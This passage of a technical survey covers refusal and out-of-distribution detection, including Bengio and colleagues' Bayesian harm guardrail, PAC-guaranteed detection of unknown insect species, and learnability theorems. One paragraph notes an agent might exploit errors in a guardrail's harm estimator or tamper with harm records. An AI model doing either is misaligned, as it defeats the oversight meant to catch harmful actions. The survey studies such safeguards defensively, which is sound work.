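The true rule must still be in the hypothesis class, and it must be right on Q as well as on P. The class must also be limited enough for the training data to narrow down how its rules label new inputs. If the class can fit any labelling of the new inputs, the worst rule that still fits the training data contradicts h on all of them, and the algorithm refuses them all whenever the penalty for a refusal is smaller than for a mistake. Kalai and Kanade add that refusing more often for some groups of people than others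 can itself be unfair, and that refusal should not become an excuse for failing to collect representative data.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Both methods above protect a classifier. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that proposes actions, and ask how to reject an action that may be harmful when its true probability of harm is unknown. They replace the hypothesis class with a list of theories about the world, each of which predicts both the data and the probability of harm from any action. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability, raising it for theories that predicted the data well. A safety check called a guardrail rejects an action if an upper bound on its probability of harm exceeds a limit C.

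The theories have been compared to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates may give too little weight to the one who is right. The highest estimate is always a valid upper bound, but if people with implausible views can join, the committee will forbid everything. The mathematical problem is to decide which theories are plausible enough to include.

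When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm never underestimates the true probability of harm. But they do not show how much data is enough, so developers cannot tell whether they have enough.

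Their more general result allows the data distribution to change over time and to depend on the agent's own actions. It relies on the fact that, whatever has been observed so far, the inverse of the true theory's posterior is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

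If the true theory had a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, then with 95% confidence its posterior never falls below 0.05%. The guardrail sets a cutoff just below 0.05% and ranks the theories by posterior. For each theory, it adds that theory's posterior to the posteriors of all the theories ranked above it, and keeps the theory if its own posterior is at least the cutoff times this sum. The sum cannot exceed 1, so the true theory is kept as long as its posterior stays at or above 0.05%, and the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then a valid bound.

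Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the probability of harm from an action under each is 0.1%, 1% and 60%, respectively. The average weighted by the posteriors is about 0.25%, so a guardrail that compares this average with a limit of 1% accepts the action. The cautious guardrail keeps all three theories and obtains a bound of 60%, so it rejects the action. This refusal is needless if the third theory is wrong.

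This is close to the unanimity rule, since an action passes only if it is safe enough under every plausible theory. A PAC guarantee limits only the average error rate over inputs from P, whereas the bound here applies to each individual action, at every time and in every context simultaneously. Here δ is the chance that the data are misleading enough to break the bound anywhere. Later inputs don't have to resemble earlier ones. But while a PAC guarantee needs no prior and works for every P, this bound requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior, and the developer needs a lower limit on that prior to set the cutoff.

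Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally probable at the start, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only for cutoffs below about 0.005% and no assurance above about 0.1%. With cutoffs near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With cutoffs near 100%, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. At larger cutoffs, the bound held much more often than the theorem implies, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimates at large cutoffs were usually too low.

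Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the risk of a whole series of actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent deaths at C = 10%. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems for realistic systems, including excessive caution, the computation needed to obtain posteriors, and errors in a neural network that estimates them. An agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the records. If the cutoff is low enough, the guardrail keeps both theories until then, so if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first act of tampering.

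Letting the agent learn from a human mentor can reduce excessive caution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that Bengio and colleagues cite, describes such a design. The agent assumes the worst about unfamiliar situations and defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. It eventually earns at least as much reward as a person would. But a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and Cohen was unsure how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

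Later research has also studied agents that ask for help. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, lists theoretical guarantees from 2025 for agents that learn this way, and experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and collaborators let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when to do so. Several established detectors of out-of-distribution inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent still playing after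 a long time has probably missed the coin, and in CoinRun running to the wrong place does no harm in the meantime.

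## Detecting insects of unknown species

Biologists monitor rivers by counting the insects in water samples, and a classifier trained on the species of interest can do the sorting. But a new sample usually contains some species that were absent from the training data, and a classifier that can only choose among known species will count them as known ones. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem. It calls inputs from unseen categories aliens, and aims for a system that raises an alarm for, say, 95% of them, so that a scientist can examine those specimens.

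A limit on false alarms, like the one Angelopoulos and colleagues certified for their detector, is easier to guarantee because developers have labelled inputs from P. Thomas Dietterich, a co-author of the insect work, told Creighton (2018) in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* that labelled training data for all the aliens cannot exist, and that if it did, one would train the classifier on it. Liu and colleagues, like Kalai and Kanade, therefore use unlabelled inputs from Q, but do not need a hypothesis class that contains the true rule.

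### Subtracting the known species

The method needs two samples and an anomaly detector. The clean sample contains only known species and comes from P. The unlabelled mixture sample comes from Q, where a fraction α of the specimens are aliens and the rest come from P. The detector learns from clean data and gives each specimen an anomaly score, higher for more unusual ones. The remaining task is to choose the threshold score above which the system raises an alarm.

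Let F_0(x), F_m(x) and F_a(x) be the shares of known specimens, mixture specimens and aliens that score at or below x. Since the mixture consists of known specimens and aliens,

F_m(x) = (1−α)·F_0(x) + α·F_a(x).

The two samples provide estimates of F_0 and F_m. If α is known, rearranging gives the alien scores without a single labelled alien:

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1−α)·F_0(x)) / α.

F_a(x) is the share of aliens that a threshold of x would miss. The algorithm sets the threshold to the highest observed score at which the estimate of F_a is at most q, the share of aliens that the user is willing to miss. This threshold estimates the q-quantile of the alien scores. A lower threshold would also catch enough aliens, but it would cause more false alarms.

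Suppose the mixture contains 1,000 specimens and α is 10%, so about 900 specimens are known and 100 are aliens. In the clean sample, 95% of specimens score at or below 0.58, so about 855 of the 900 known specimens in the mixture should too. If 860 specimens in the mixture score at or below 0.58, about five of them are aliens, and this threshold misses about 5% of the aliens. At or below 0.60 are 97% of the clean sample and 880 specimens in the mixture. About 873 of those 880 are known and seven are aliens, so this threshold misses about 7% of the aliens. For q = 5%, the algorithm therefore chooses 0.58 over 0.60, and 5% of the known specimens will cause false alarms.

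### How many specimens it takes

The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers. If 870 specimens score at or below 0.58 instead of 860, the estimated share of missed aliens jumps from 5% to 15%. An error in F_m is multiplied by 1/α in F_a, so one percentage point becomes ten. Sampling errors shrink like 1/√n, so offsetting this factor takes 1/α² times as many specimens.

Liu and colleagues prove that if each sample contains

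n > ½ · ln(2 / (1−√(1−δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2−α)/α)²

specimens, then with probability at least 1−δ the system detects at least a share 1−q−ε of the aliens. Here ε is the additional share of aliens that the system may miss because the samples are finite, so the total tolerance for missed aliens is q+ε.

The proof uses Massart's 1990 result that the chance of an estimated curve, such as that for F_0, being off by more than t at any score is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If neither estimated curve is off by more than t, the error in F_a is at most t/α + (1−α)t/α = t(2−α)/α. Setting this to ε, and requiring the curve from each of the two independent samples to be within t with probability √(1−δ), gives the formula. Massart's bound covers all scores at once, so unlike the proof for SGR, it still holds when the threshold depends on the data.

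For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Share of aliens (α) | Specimens needed in each sample | Aliens among them in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 66,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 346,000 |

The rarer the aliens are, the more of them the mixture must contain before they stand out from the random variation in the known specimens, so collecting until it contains some fixed number of aliens is not enough.

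With q = 5%, these samples guarantee a detection rate of 90%, not 95%. To guarantee 95% with q and ε both at 2.5%, each sample would need about 1.26 million specimens when α is 10%. Dietterich told Creighton that the method can guarantee finding 99% of new objects. That requires an ε below 1%, so each sample would need at least 7.9 million specimens at the same α.

### Results with smaller samples

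Liu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with nine measurements per specimen. For known specimens, every measurement followed a bell curve around 0. For aliens, three or four measurements, chosen at random, followed a bell curve around 3 instead. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that a few splits are enough to isolate. They ran each setting 100 times with a detection target of 95%:

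| α | Detected, n = 100 | Detected, n = 1,000 | Detected, n = 10,000 | False alarms, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |

With 10,000 specimens in each sample, the average detection rate was close to the target unless insects of unknown species were very rare. The ideal threshold would have given 1.4% false alarms.

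The theorem guarantees much lower detection rates than the experiment achieved. For α = 10% and n = 10,000, it guarantees detection of only 67% of the aliens, whereas 95 of the 100 runs detected about 92% or more. Guaranteeing 92% would take 862,000 specimens per sample, 86 times as many as the experiment used. For α = 1%, the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size, but 95 of the 100 runs still detected about 85% or more.

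When samples are small or aliens rare, the threshold tends to be too high. One likely reason is that the algorithm takes the highest score at which a noisy estimate is at most q, so errors in the estimate tend to push the threshold up. The estimated curve can also fall as the score rises, or be negative, which is impossible for the true curve. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by fitting the closest curve that never falls. For α = 10% and n = 10,000, this raised detection from 95.1% to 96.4%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 19.2%.

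They also used eight real datasets, treating some classes as known and the others as aliens. On six of these, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. On the smallest, with 568 handwritten digits per sample, the system detected only about 88% of the aliens at α = 10%. On MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, it detected 97% at the same α, with a false alarm rate of 40%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 known classes of photographs and 800 alien ones, it detected 90%, with a false alarm rate of 62%.

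### The cost of a poor detector

The theorem holds for any detector, even a useless one. If the scores had the same distribution for aliens and known specimens, a threshold that catches 95% of the aliens would also flag 95% of the known specimens. In a survey of 10,000 specimens with 1,000 aliens, the scientist would have to examine 950 aliens and 8,550 false alarms. The number of false alarms would fall to 3,600 at the 40% false alarm rate for MNIST, and to 126 at the 1.4% rate of the best simulations.

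Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments in an extended version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, and false alarm rates on the UCI data ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. Isolation forests did very badly on a dataset of forest types, where scores from a classifier trained to tell the clean sample from the mixture worked better. Developers can detect such problems before using the system by counting how many known specimens in the clean sample exceed the threshold. With 10,000 clean specimens and δ = 0.05, the true false alarm rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the observed one.

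Unknown insect species are hard to detect because they often closely resemble known ones. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each specimen with the known species it most resembles, instead of measuring how unusual it is overall. It also trains on images of other species, which the classifier does not have to name, to learn where each known species ends. In tests on images from Central America, a random unknown specimen scored higher than a random known one 95.8% of the time for unknown moths from the same region, 98.7% for moths from elsewhere, and 99.1% for species other than moths. On a separate set from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the false positive rate at 95% detection was 16.1%, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method.

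These results are measured and have no PAC guarantee, and finding the threshold for 95% detection requires labelled unknown specimens. In a survey without such labels, the subtraction method could set the threshold from CUBE's scores. Other evidence may also improve the scores. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, mentions a model that combines images with DNA barcodes and detects unseen species well.

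### Knowing the share of aliens

Biologists rarely know α exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound α′ is enough if the detector is admissible, meaning that F_0(x) ≥ F_m(x) at every score x, so aliens tend to score higher than known specimens. Overestimating α amounts to counting some known specimens as aliens. Because known specimens tend to score lower, this lowers the threshold, and the system catches more real aliens. If the detector is not admissible, overestimating α could raise the threshold instead.

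An underestimate is more dangerous. In the example with 1,000 specimens, using 9% instead of 10% makes the estimated share of missed aliens negative at a threshold of 0.60. The algorithm therefore accepts 0.60 or a higher threshold, although 0.60 already misses 7% of the aliens.

But even a small overestimate of α can cause many false alarms. Suppose α is 10% and the developer uses 11%. For every ten real aliens, the algorithm then counts one known specimen as an eleventh alien, and it has to catch 95% of the eleven. It may miss 0.55 of them on average, so even if it catches every real alien, it must flag at least 45% of known specimens. This would happen even with unlimited data and a perfect detector. In an experiment with space-shuttle sensor data, raising the estimate from the true 40% to 40.8% increased detection from 94.8% to 99.7%, but it also increased the false alarm rate from 6%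 to 22%.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the bound from domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of part of the mixture. Inspection gives a tight bound only if it covers many specimens. If an expert finds 30 aliens among 300 random specimens, the upper bound on α at 95% confidence is about 13%, and the system would have to flag more than three quarters of known specimens.

If an expert can recognize aliens, a simpler method is to label random specimens from the mixture until 59 aliens turn up, then set the threshold just below their lowest score. This misses more than 5% of aliens only if none of the 59 is among the lowest-scoring 5% of aliens, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. When α is 10%, the method takes about 590 labelled specimens, whereas the theorem requires more than a million unlabelled ones in each sample. The threshold may be lower than necessary,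 but it doesn't depend on α. The subtraction method is therefore most useful when labelling is impractical and a tight bound on α is available from another source.

Estimating α from the two samples alone cannot restore the guarantee. A mixture with 10% aliens can also be described as one with 20% "aliens", half of which have the same distribution as the known species. The usual estimators therefore estimate the smallest α that fits the data, which is too low if some aliens are indistinguishable from known specimens. The 2022 paper cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no method can give a useful upper confidence bound even on this smallest value for all distributions, unless the clean data are restricted, for example to finitely many possible inputs.

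Liu and colleagues nevertheless compared nine estimators, including a new one based on resampling. Most improved with larger samples, and combining them with the subtraction method gave high detection and few false alarms on several of the larger datasets. They recommend computing three estimates and using the new estimator's value if all three are similar. Otherwise, they recommend an estimator called C-ROC, although it tended to err in the unsafe direction in their simulations by underestimating α.

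*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for the share of a new class by assuming a particular form for the density ratios between classes. The new class may overlap with known ones, but the intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples and if the assumed form is correct.

### When the species change

The guarantee also assumes that later aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture sample, although their share may change. This is a strong assumption for insects. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 90% of the Earth's species are unknown. A different river or season could bring different unknown species, and Tan and colleagues' results show that some kinds are harder to detect than others.

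A detection rate of 95% is an average over the aliens in the mixture. Suppose 80% of them belong to species the detector always detects, and 20% to a species it detects three times out of four. If only the second species appears next year, the detection rate falls to 75%. An adversary who submitted only aliens with low anomaly scores could lower it further. Liu and colleagues state that a PAC-style guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings, because there is no fixed distribution of aliens, and that such settings need another kind of guarantee.

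The subtraction also requires the known specimens in the mixture to have the same distribution as the clean sample. Clean samples are often curated, while specimens from a river may be damaged or badly lit. Suppose that in the earlier example only 93% of the known specimens in the river, instead of 95%, score at or below 0.58. The estimated share of missed aliens at that score then drops from 5% to −13%, so the algorithm sets a higher threshold and misses too many aliens.

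A change in the proportions of the known species can have the same effect. A standard assumption in this field is that every known input is equally likely to end up in the clean sample. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024) shows that this assumption fails when the proportions differ between the samples. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) allows the proportions to change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same.

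Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) drop that condition too in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. Their method, CoLOR, requires that some rule in the hypothesis class perfectly separates the new class from the known ones, and that any known input that can occur in the mixture can also occur in the clean sample. In their tests on images and product reviews, it outperformed earlier methods under such shifts, even when the new class was rare. They also prove that a weaker condition, which is enough when only the proportions change, is not enough here, because every algorithm does no better than chance in some cases that satisfy it, even though a perfect rule exists.

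## Whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be learned

Liu and colleagues could limit the share of missed aliens because their sample from Q contained aliens. Often a developer has to choose a refusal rule before the system meets anything unfamiliar, using only examples from P. This problem is as old as PAC learning. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) recall that Valiant discussed it in 1984, using the example of telling elephants from everything else. Valiant thought it reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but less reasonable to do so for non-elephants.

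Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, ask when a detector trained in this way can have a PAC guarantee. In their framework, familiar inputs come from P and belong to one of several known classes. Unfamiliar inputs come from another distribution, U, and all belong to one extra class, "unknown". In use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, so

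Q = (1−α)·P + α·U.

A rule gives each input a known label or the label "unknown", which amounts to refusing it. Its error rate on Q is

(1−α)·e_P + α·e_U,

where e_P is the share of familiar inputs that it mislabels or refuses, and e_U is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it answers, necessarily wrongly.

The learner receives n labelled examples from P, the hypothesis class, and the set of allowed combinations of P, U and α. It receives neither examples from U nor the value of α. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every allowed combination. Fang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a guarantee that, given enough examples, the excess error stays within any chosen tolerance with at least a chosen probability.

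### One rule for two jobs

Their necessary condition for learnability is that, for every α from 0 up to 1,

min[(1−α)·e_P + α·e_U] = (1−α)·min e_P + α·min e_U,

where each minimum is over the rules in the class. In words, a single rule must be as good as any other on familiar inputs and also as good as any other at refusing unfamiliar ones (or come arbitrarily close to this). The reason is that the training data do not depend on α, so the learner's choice of rule cannot depend on it either. Plotted against α, the learner's error rate is a straight line. The lowest possible error rate may be a curve that bulges upwards, and no straight line can follow it all the way.

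Suppose a vending machine learns to recognize coins by weight. Its training coins are all genuine and weigh 7.5 grams, but the forgeries in circulation also weigh 7.5 grams. In town A, 10% of the inserted coins are forged, and in town B 90% are. The best rule in A accepts every coin and the best rule in B refuses every coin, and each has an error rate of 10%. The training data are the same in both towns, so the machine must accept 7.5-gram coins with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the machine's error rates in the two towns add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%.

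Fang and colleagues use a single shared input like this one to prove their general theorem. If every P and U is allowed, detection is not learnable for any set of rules in which two disagree about which inputs to refuse. For fully connected neural networks with only one known class, allowing even one pair of overlapping distributions makes detection unlearnable. They conjecture that some overlapping cases may still be learnable with several known classes.

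Part of the difficulty is that α is unknown. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the learner is given α. A machine given the information that it was in town A would accept everything, and no rule could do better. Garov and Chaudhuri also doubt that it makes sense to ask a detector which distribution produced an input when both could have.

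But overlap is a problem even when α plays no role. Fang and colleagues also consider detectors that only rank inputs by familiarity. They measure these by AUC, the probability that a random familiar input ranks above a random unfamiliar one, counting a tie as half. Suppose half of the genuine coins weigh 7.4 grams and half weigh 7.6. The forger in town A copies the lighter coin, and the one in town B copies the heavier. Ranking 7.4 grams as less familiar than 7.6 gives an AUC of 0.75 in town A but 0.25 in town B, and the opposite ranking swaps these values.

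### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide

A natural restriction is to allow only pairs in which P and U have no inputs in common. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if the class meets three conditions: each input is refused by at least one rule; the accept-or-refuse decisions have finite VC dimension; and there is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept. Most practical classes meet all three when the inputs are continuous measurements.

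Because the VC dimension is finite, any large enough set of inputs can be split into accepted and refused inputs in a way that no rule produces. The proof makes the accepted inputs in such a split familiar and the refused ones unfamiliar, so no rule accepts every familiar input and refuses every unfamiliar one. For example, suppose the machine can accept only one range of weights, and genuine coins weigh 4 or 8 grams while forgeries weigh 6. Any range that contains both genuine weights also contains the forged one, so the best choice again depends on α.

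A richer set of rules would avoid this particular problem. Fang and colleagues consider the case where there are finitely many possible inputs, the familiar inputs all belong to one known class, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. They show that if the set of rules includes the one that accepts everything, detection is learnable exactly when the set contains essentially every possible rule. Large enough neural networks meet this condition, including those that reject an input when its softmax score is below a threshold.

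Digital images are finite in number, so this result applies to them, but a theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri shows that it guarantees little. Suppose there are 3,000 possible inputs, of which 2,000 are familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar, and the learner has 1,000 examples. At least 2,000 inputs remain unseen, and at least half of those are familiar. If the learner cannot tell the familiar ones from the unfamiliar ones, refusing all unseen inputs means refusing at least half of P, while accepting them all means accepting all of U. In general, a learner with at most a third as many examples as there are possible inputs has, for some allowed pair, an expected error rate of at least α or (1−α)/2, whichever is smaller. Any practical image classifier is in this position, since there are about 10²³⁶ possible images even at 28 by 28 pixels in black and white. At α = 10%, the bound means that the learner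 does no better than if it never refused.

The neural network result is also about what some algorithm could choose from the training data. An ordinary softmax detector uses a network trained only to classify, and the theorem does not show that this training produces a good refusal rule.

### Restrictions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes easier if the learner knows more about P or U. Fang and colleagues prove that, if only finitely many training distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each P, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on P and on every U allowed alongside it. The excess error then shrinks roughly like 1/√n. They argue that the assumption is realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets. But a developer with a new dataset has a sample from an unknown P and no list of candidate distributions.

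Another of their results assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread out. The learner knows a reference measure μ, such as length or volume, and a number b, and an even mixture of P and U has a density with respect to μ that lies between 1/b and b wherever μ is positive. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if some rule in the class is always right and the class is not too rich.

The case of one known class shows why this helps. Among the rules that accept all the training examples, the learner can pick the one whose accepted region is smallest according to μ. This region is no larger than the true familiar region, so the part it wrongly includes is no larger than the part it wrongly leaves out. Given the limits on the density, if the rule refuses a share ε of P, it accepts at most a share b²·ε of U. With b = 3, a rule that refuses 1% of familiar inputs accepts at most 9% of unfamiliar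 ones.

Lee and colleagues need less knowledge. They study learning from positive examples only, which is the same problem with one known class. According to older results, almost no interesting class is learnable this way, not even halfspaces in the plane. They add unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D and assume that, for every set S of inputs,

Q(S) ≤ (1/σ)·D(S)^(1/q),

with known constants σ and q. When q = 1, no input is more than 1/σ times as probable under Q as under D. This limit is relative to D, so P may still have blind spots. D can also contain a lot of irrelevant material. If half of it comes from Q and the other half from anywhere else, σ is 1/2.

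Under this assumption, every class with a finite VC dimension d becomes learnable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows like (d + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q). For ε = 1%, σ = 1/2 and q = 1, this is 40,000 × (d + ln(1/δ)). Simply minimizing mistakes on the training data provably fails here, so the learning algorithm solves a series of constrained problems instead, and the resulting rule may lie outside the original class. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for unions of intervals in the same setting. The ideal reference would be Q itself, which Rejectron uses in the form of unlabelled test inputs.

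### A sample size that depends on the data

Fang and colleagues require one error bound ε(n) for all allowed distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. For a given ε and δ, the same number of examples must be enough for every allowed P and U. They also define non-uniform learnability, in which the learner determines when to stop drawing examples. It must eventually stop and then meet the same tolerance and confidence level, but the number of examples may depend on the distribution, which in practice means P, since the learner receives no examples from U.

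Even this weaker requirement cannot be met if the only assumption is that P and U do not overlap. Suppose genuine coins are equally likely to have any weight between 7 and 8 grams. The training data would almost certainly look the same if genuine coins avoided a tiny gap around some weight y and every forgery weighed exactly y. In that case, the machine's error rate stays at or below λ only if it accepts a coin of weight y with a probability of at most λ/α. Because y could be any weight in the range, the machine must also reject, on average, at least a share 1−λ/α of genuine coins when there is no gap. This adds (1−α)(1−λ/α) to its error rate, which stays within λ only if λ ≥ α(1−α). With α = 10%, the bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every coin.

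This example refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class has a finite VC dimension and, for each allowed pair, contains a rule that does both jobs well. The example needs only rules of the form "accept every weight in the range except one", which form a class with a VC dimension of 1.

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results start from a cautious procedure that rejects an input if it could be unfamiliar under any allowed pair of distributions consistent with the training data. This resembles the unanimity rule, but with pairs of distributions instead of classification rules. The procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, but the difficulty is keeping it from rejecting too many familiar ones.

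Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example. If familiar inputs are never more than R apart, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space around them into M small cubes, each so small that one training example makes the detector accept the whole cube. With k measurements per input, M is less than (2√k·R/τ)^k. Cubes that each hold less than a share ε/M of P hold less than ε together, so the sample needs to hit only the others. By the counting argument for finite hypothesis classes, with cubes in place of rules and ε/M in place of ε,

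n ≥ (M/ε)·ln(M/δ)

is enough. (The paper prints ln(M/ε), but its own proof gives ln(M/δ).) For R = 10τ, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001:

| Measurements per input (k) | Cubes (M) | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 42,000 | 73 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ |

These numbers are upper limits for the worst P. Cubes that contain no familiar inputs need no examples, so if the inputs have ten measurements but occupy only 800 cubes, 1.1 million examples are enough. Real data often fill only a small part of the space, which may be one reason detectors based on distance work better than one would expect from the table.

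If familiar inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, no single sample size is enough, but detection is still non-uniformly learnable. The learner first draws (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) examples, or about 1,520 for the same ε and δ, and finds the distance from the first example to the farthest one. With high probability, a ball of this radius around the first example contains nearly all of P. The learner then covers the ball with cubes as before. With one measurement per input, it needs about 42,000 further examples if the radius is 10τ, and about 6 million if it is 1,000τ.

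Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain guarantees without a minimum distance:

| What the learner knows, besides no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | What the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | – |
| P and U are more than τ apart | Yes | If familiar inputs lie within a known distance R of each other | Inputs within τ of an example |
| The density of P, or of U, changes gradually | Yes | If familiar inputs lie within a known distance R of each other | Small cubes with enough examples |
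| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions | – |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and P has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions | The convex hull of the examples |

A density that changes gradually must fall towards zero as it nears the region covered by the other distribution, so few inputs lie close to the boundary. The learner must know how fast the density can change. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions, such as the Gaussian, are smooth enough. However, the theorem does not apply to a Gaussian P, because its density is positive everywhere and any U would overlap with it.

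A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the familiar region is convex, it contains the convex hull of the examples, which is the smallest convex region around them. A detector that accepts only inputs in the hull fails if P puts most of its probability on the edge of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample leaves out almost the whole edge. The unanimity rule refuses every new input in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example with two arcs for the same reason. If P has a density, the edge has probability zero and the hull covers nearly all of P's probability once there are enough examples. The number needed depends on how much probability lies near the edge.

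### How harsh the worst case is

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work in every setting. They are optimistic about cases where unfamiliar inputs differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, such as handwritten digits given to a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They state that in these cases a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds as the sample grows, provided that the inputs lie in a bounded region and the known classes are learnable. If the unfamiliar inputs come from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with other classes, the distributions may overlap, and the impossibility theorems may apply.

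Newer negative results vary in how much they add. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that for any P and any detector, there is some U on which the detector does no better than random guessing. One such U is P itself, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that works whenever U is clearly different from P. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes a more specific failure. Suppose an input has two independent parts, and a network learns, without class labels, a task that depends only on the first. If the network keeps no more information than the task requires, it discards the second part. A detector that uses this network cannot detect any change in that part, however large.

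Garov and Chaudhuri think the usual standard may be too severe. It requires the algorithm to succeed even if an adversary picks P and U to defeat it, and benchmark comparisons have no such adversary. They suggest studying the average error over the allowed distributions instead, or letting the detector see a batch of test inputs. They admit that their theorems do not yet explain why detectors work as well as they do in practice.

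The average is a reasonable standard for a camera that photographs new kinds of animals, but a poor one for a spam filter, whose opponents look for inputs that it wrongly accepts. Using the average also requires someone to decide how probable each kind of unfamiliar input is. The impossibility theorems are correct under either view. The disagreement is about which pairs of P and U are realistic, and examples from P cannot settle it. With held-out examples, a developer can measure how many familiar inputs a detector refuses, but not whether τ is small enough to reject unfamiliar ones. Halving τ as a precaution multiplies the number of cubes by 2^k, where k is the number of measurements, so ten measurements require about a thousand times as many cubes.

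Recent theorems about practical detectors also assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are well separated. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes a gap Δ between the average scores of the two groups. It shows that the fraction of familiar inputs on the wrong side of the threshold is at most 4s²/Δ², where s is the standard deviation of their scores. If the gap is ten times s, this limit is 4%. The inequality does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs fall on the wrong side, which also depends on how widely their scores vary.

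*A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the share of unfamiliar images accepted by detectors that compare images with text descriptions of the known classes. If η is the gap and v is the variance of the unfamiliar scores, this share is at most v/(v + η²/4). Even with a gap of four standard deviations, the bound is still 20%. To calculate it, a developer must know the gap, and estimating the gap would normally require unfamiliar images.

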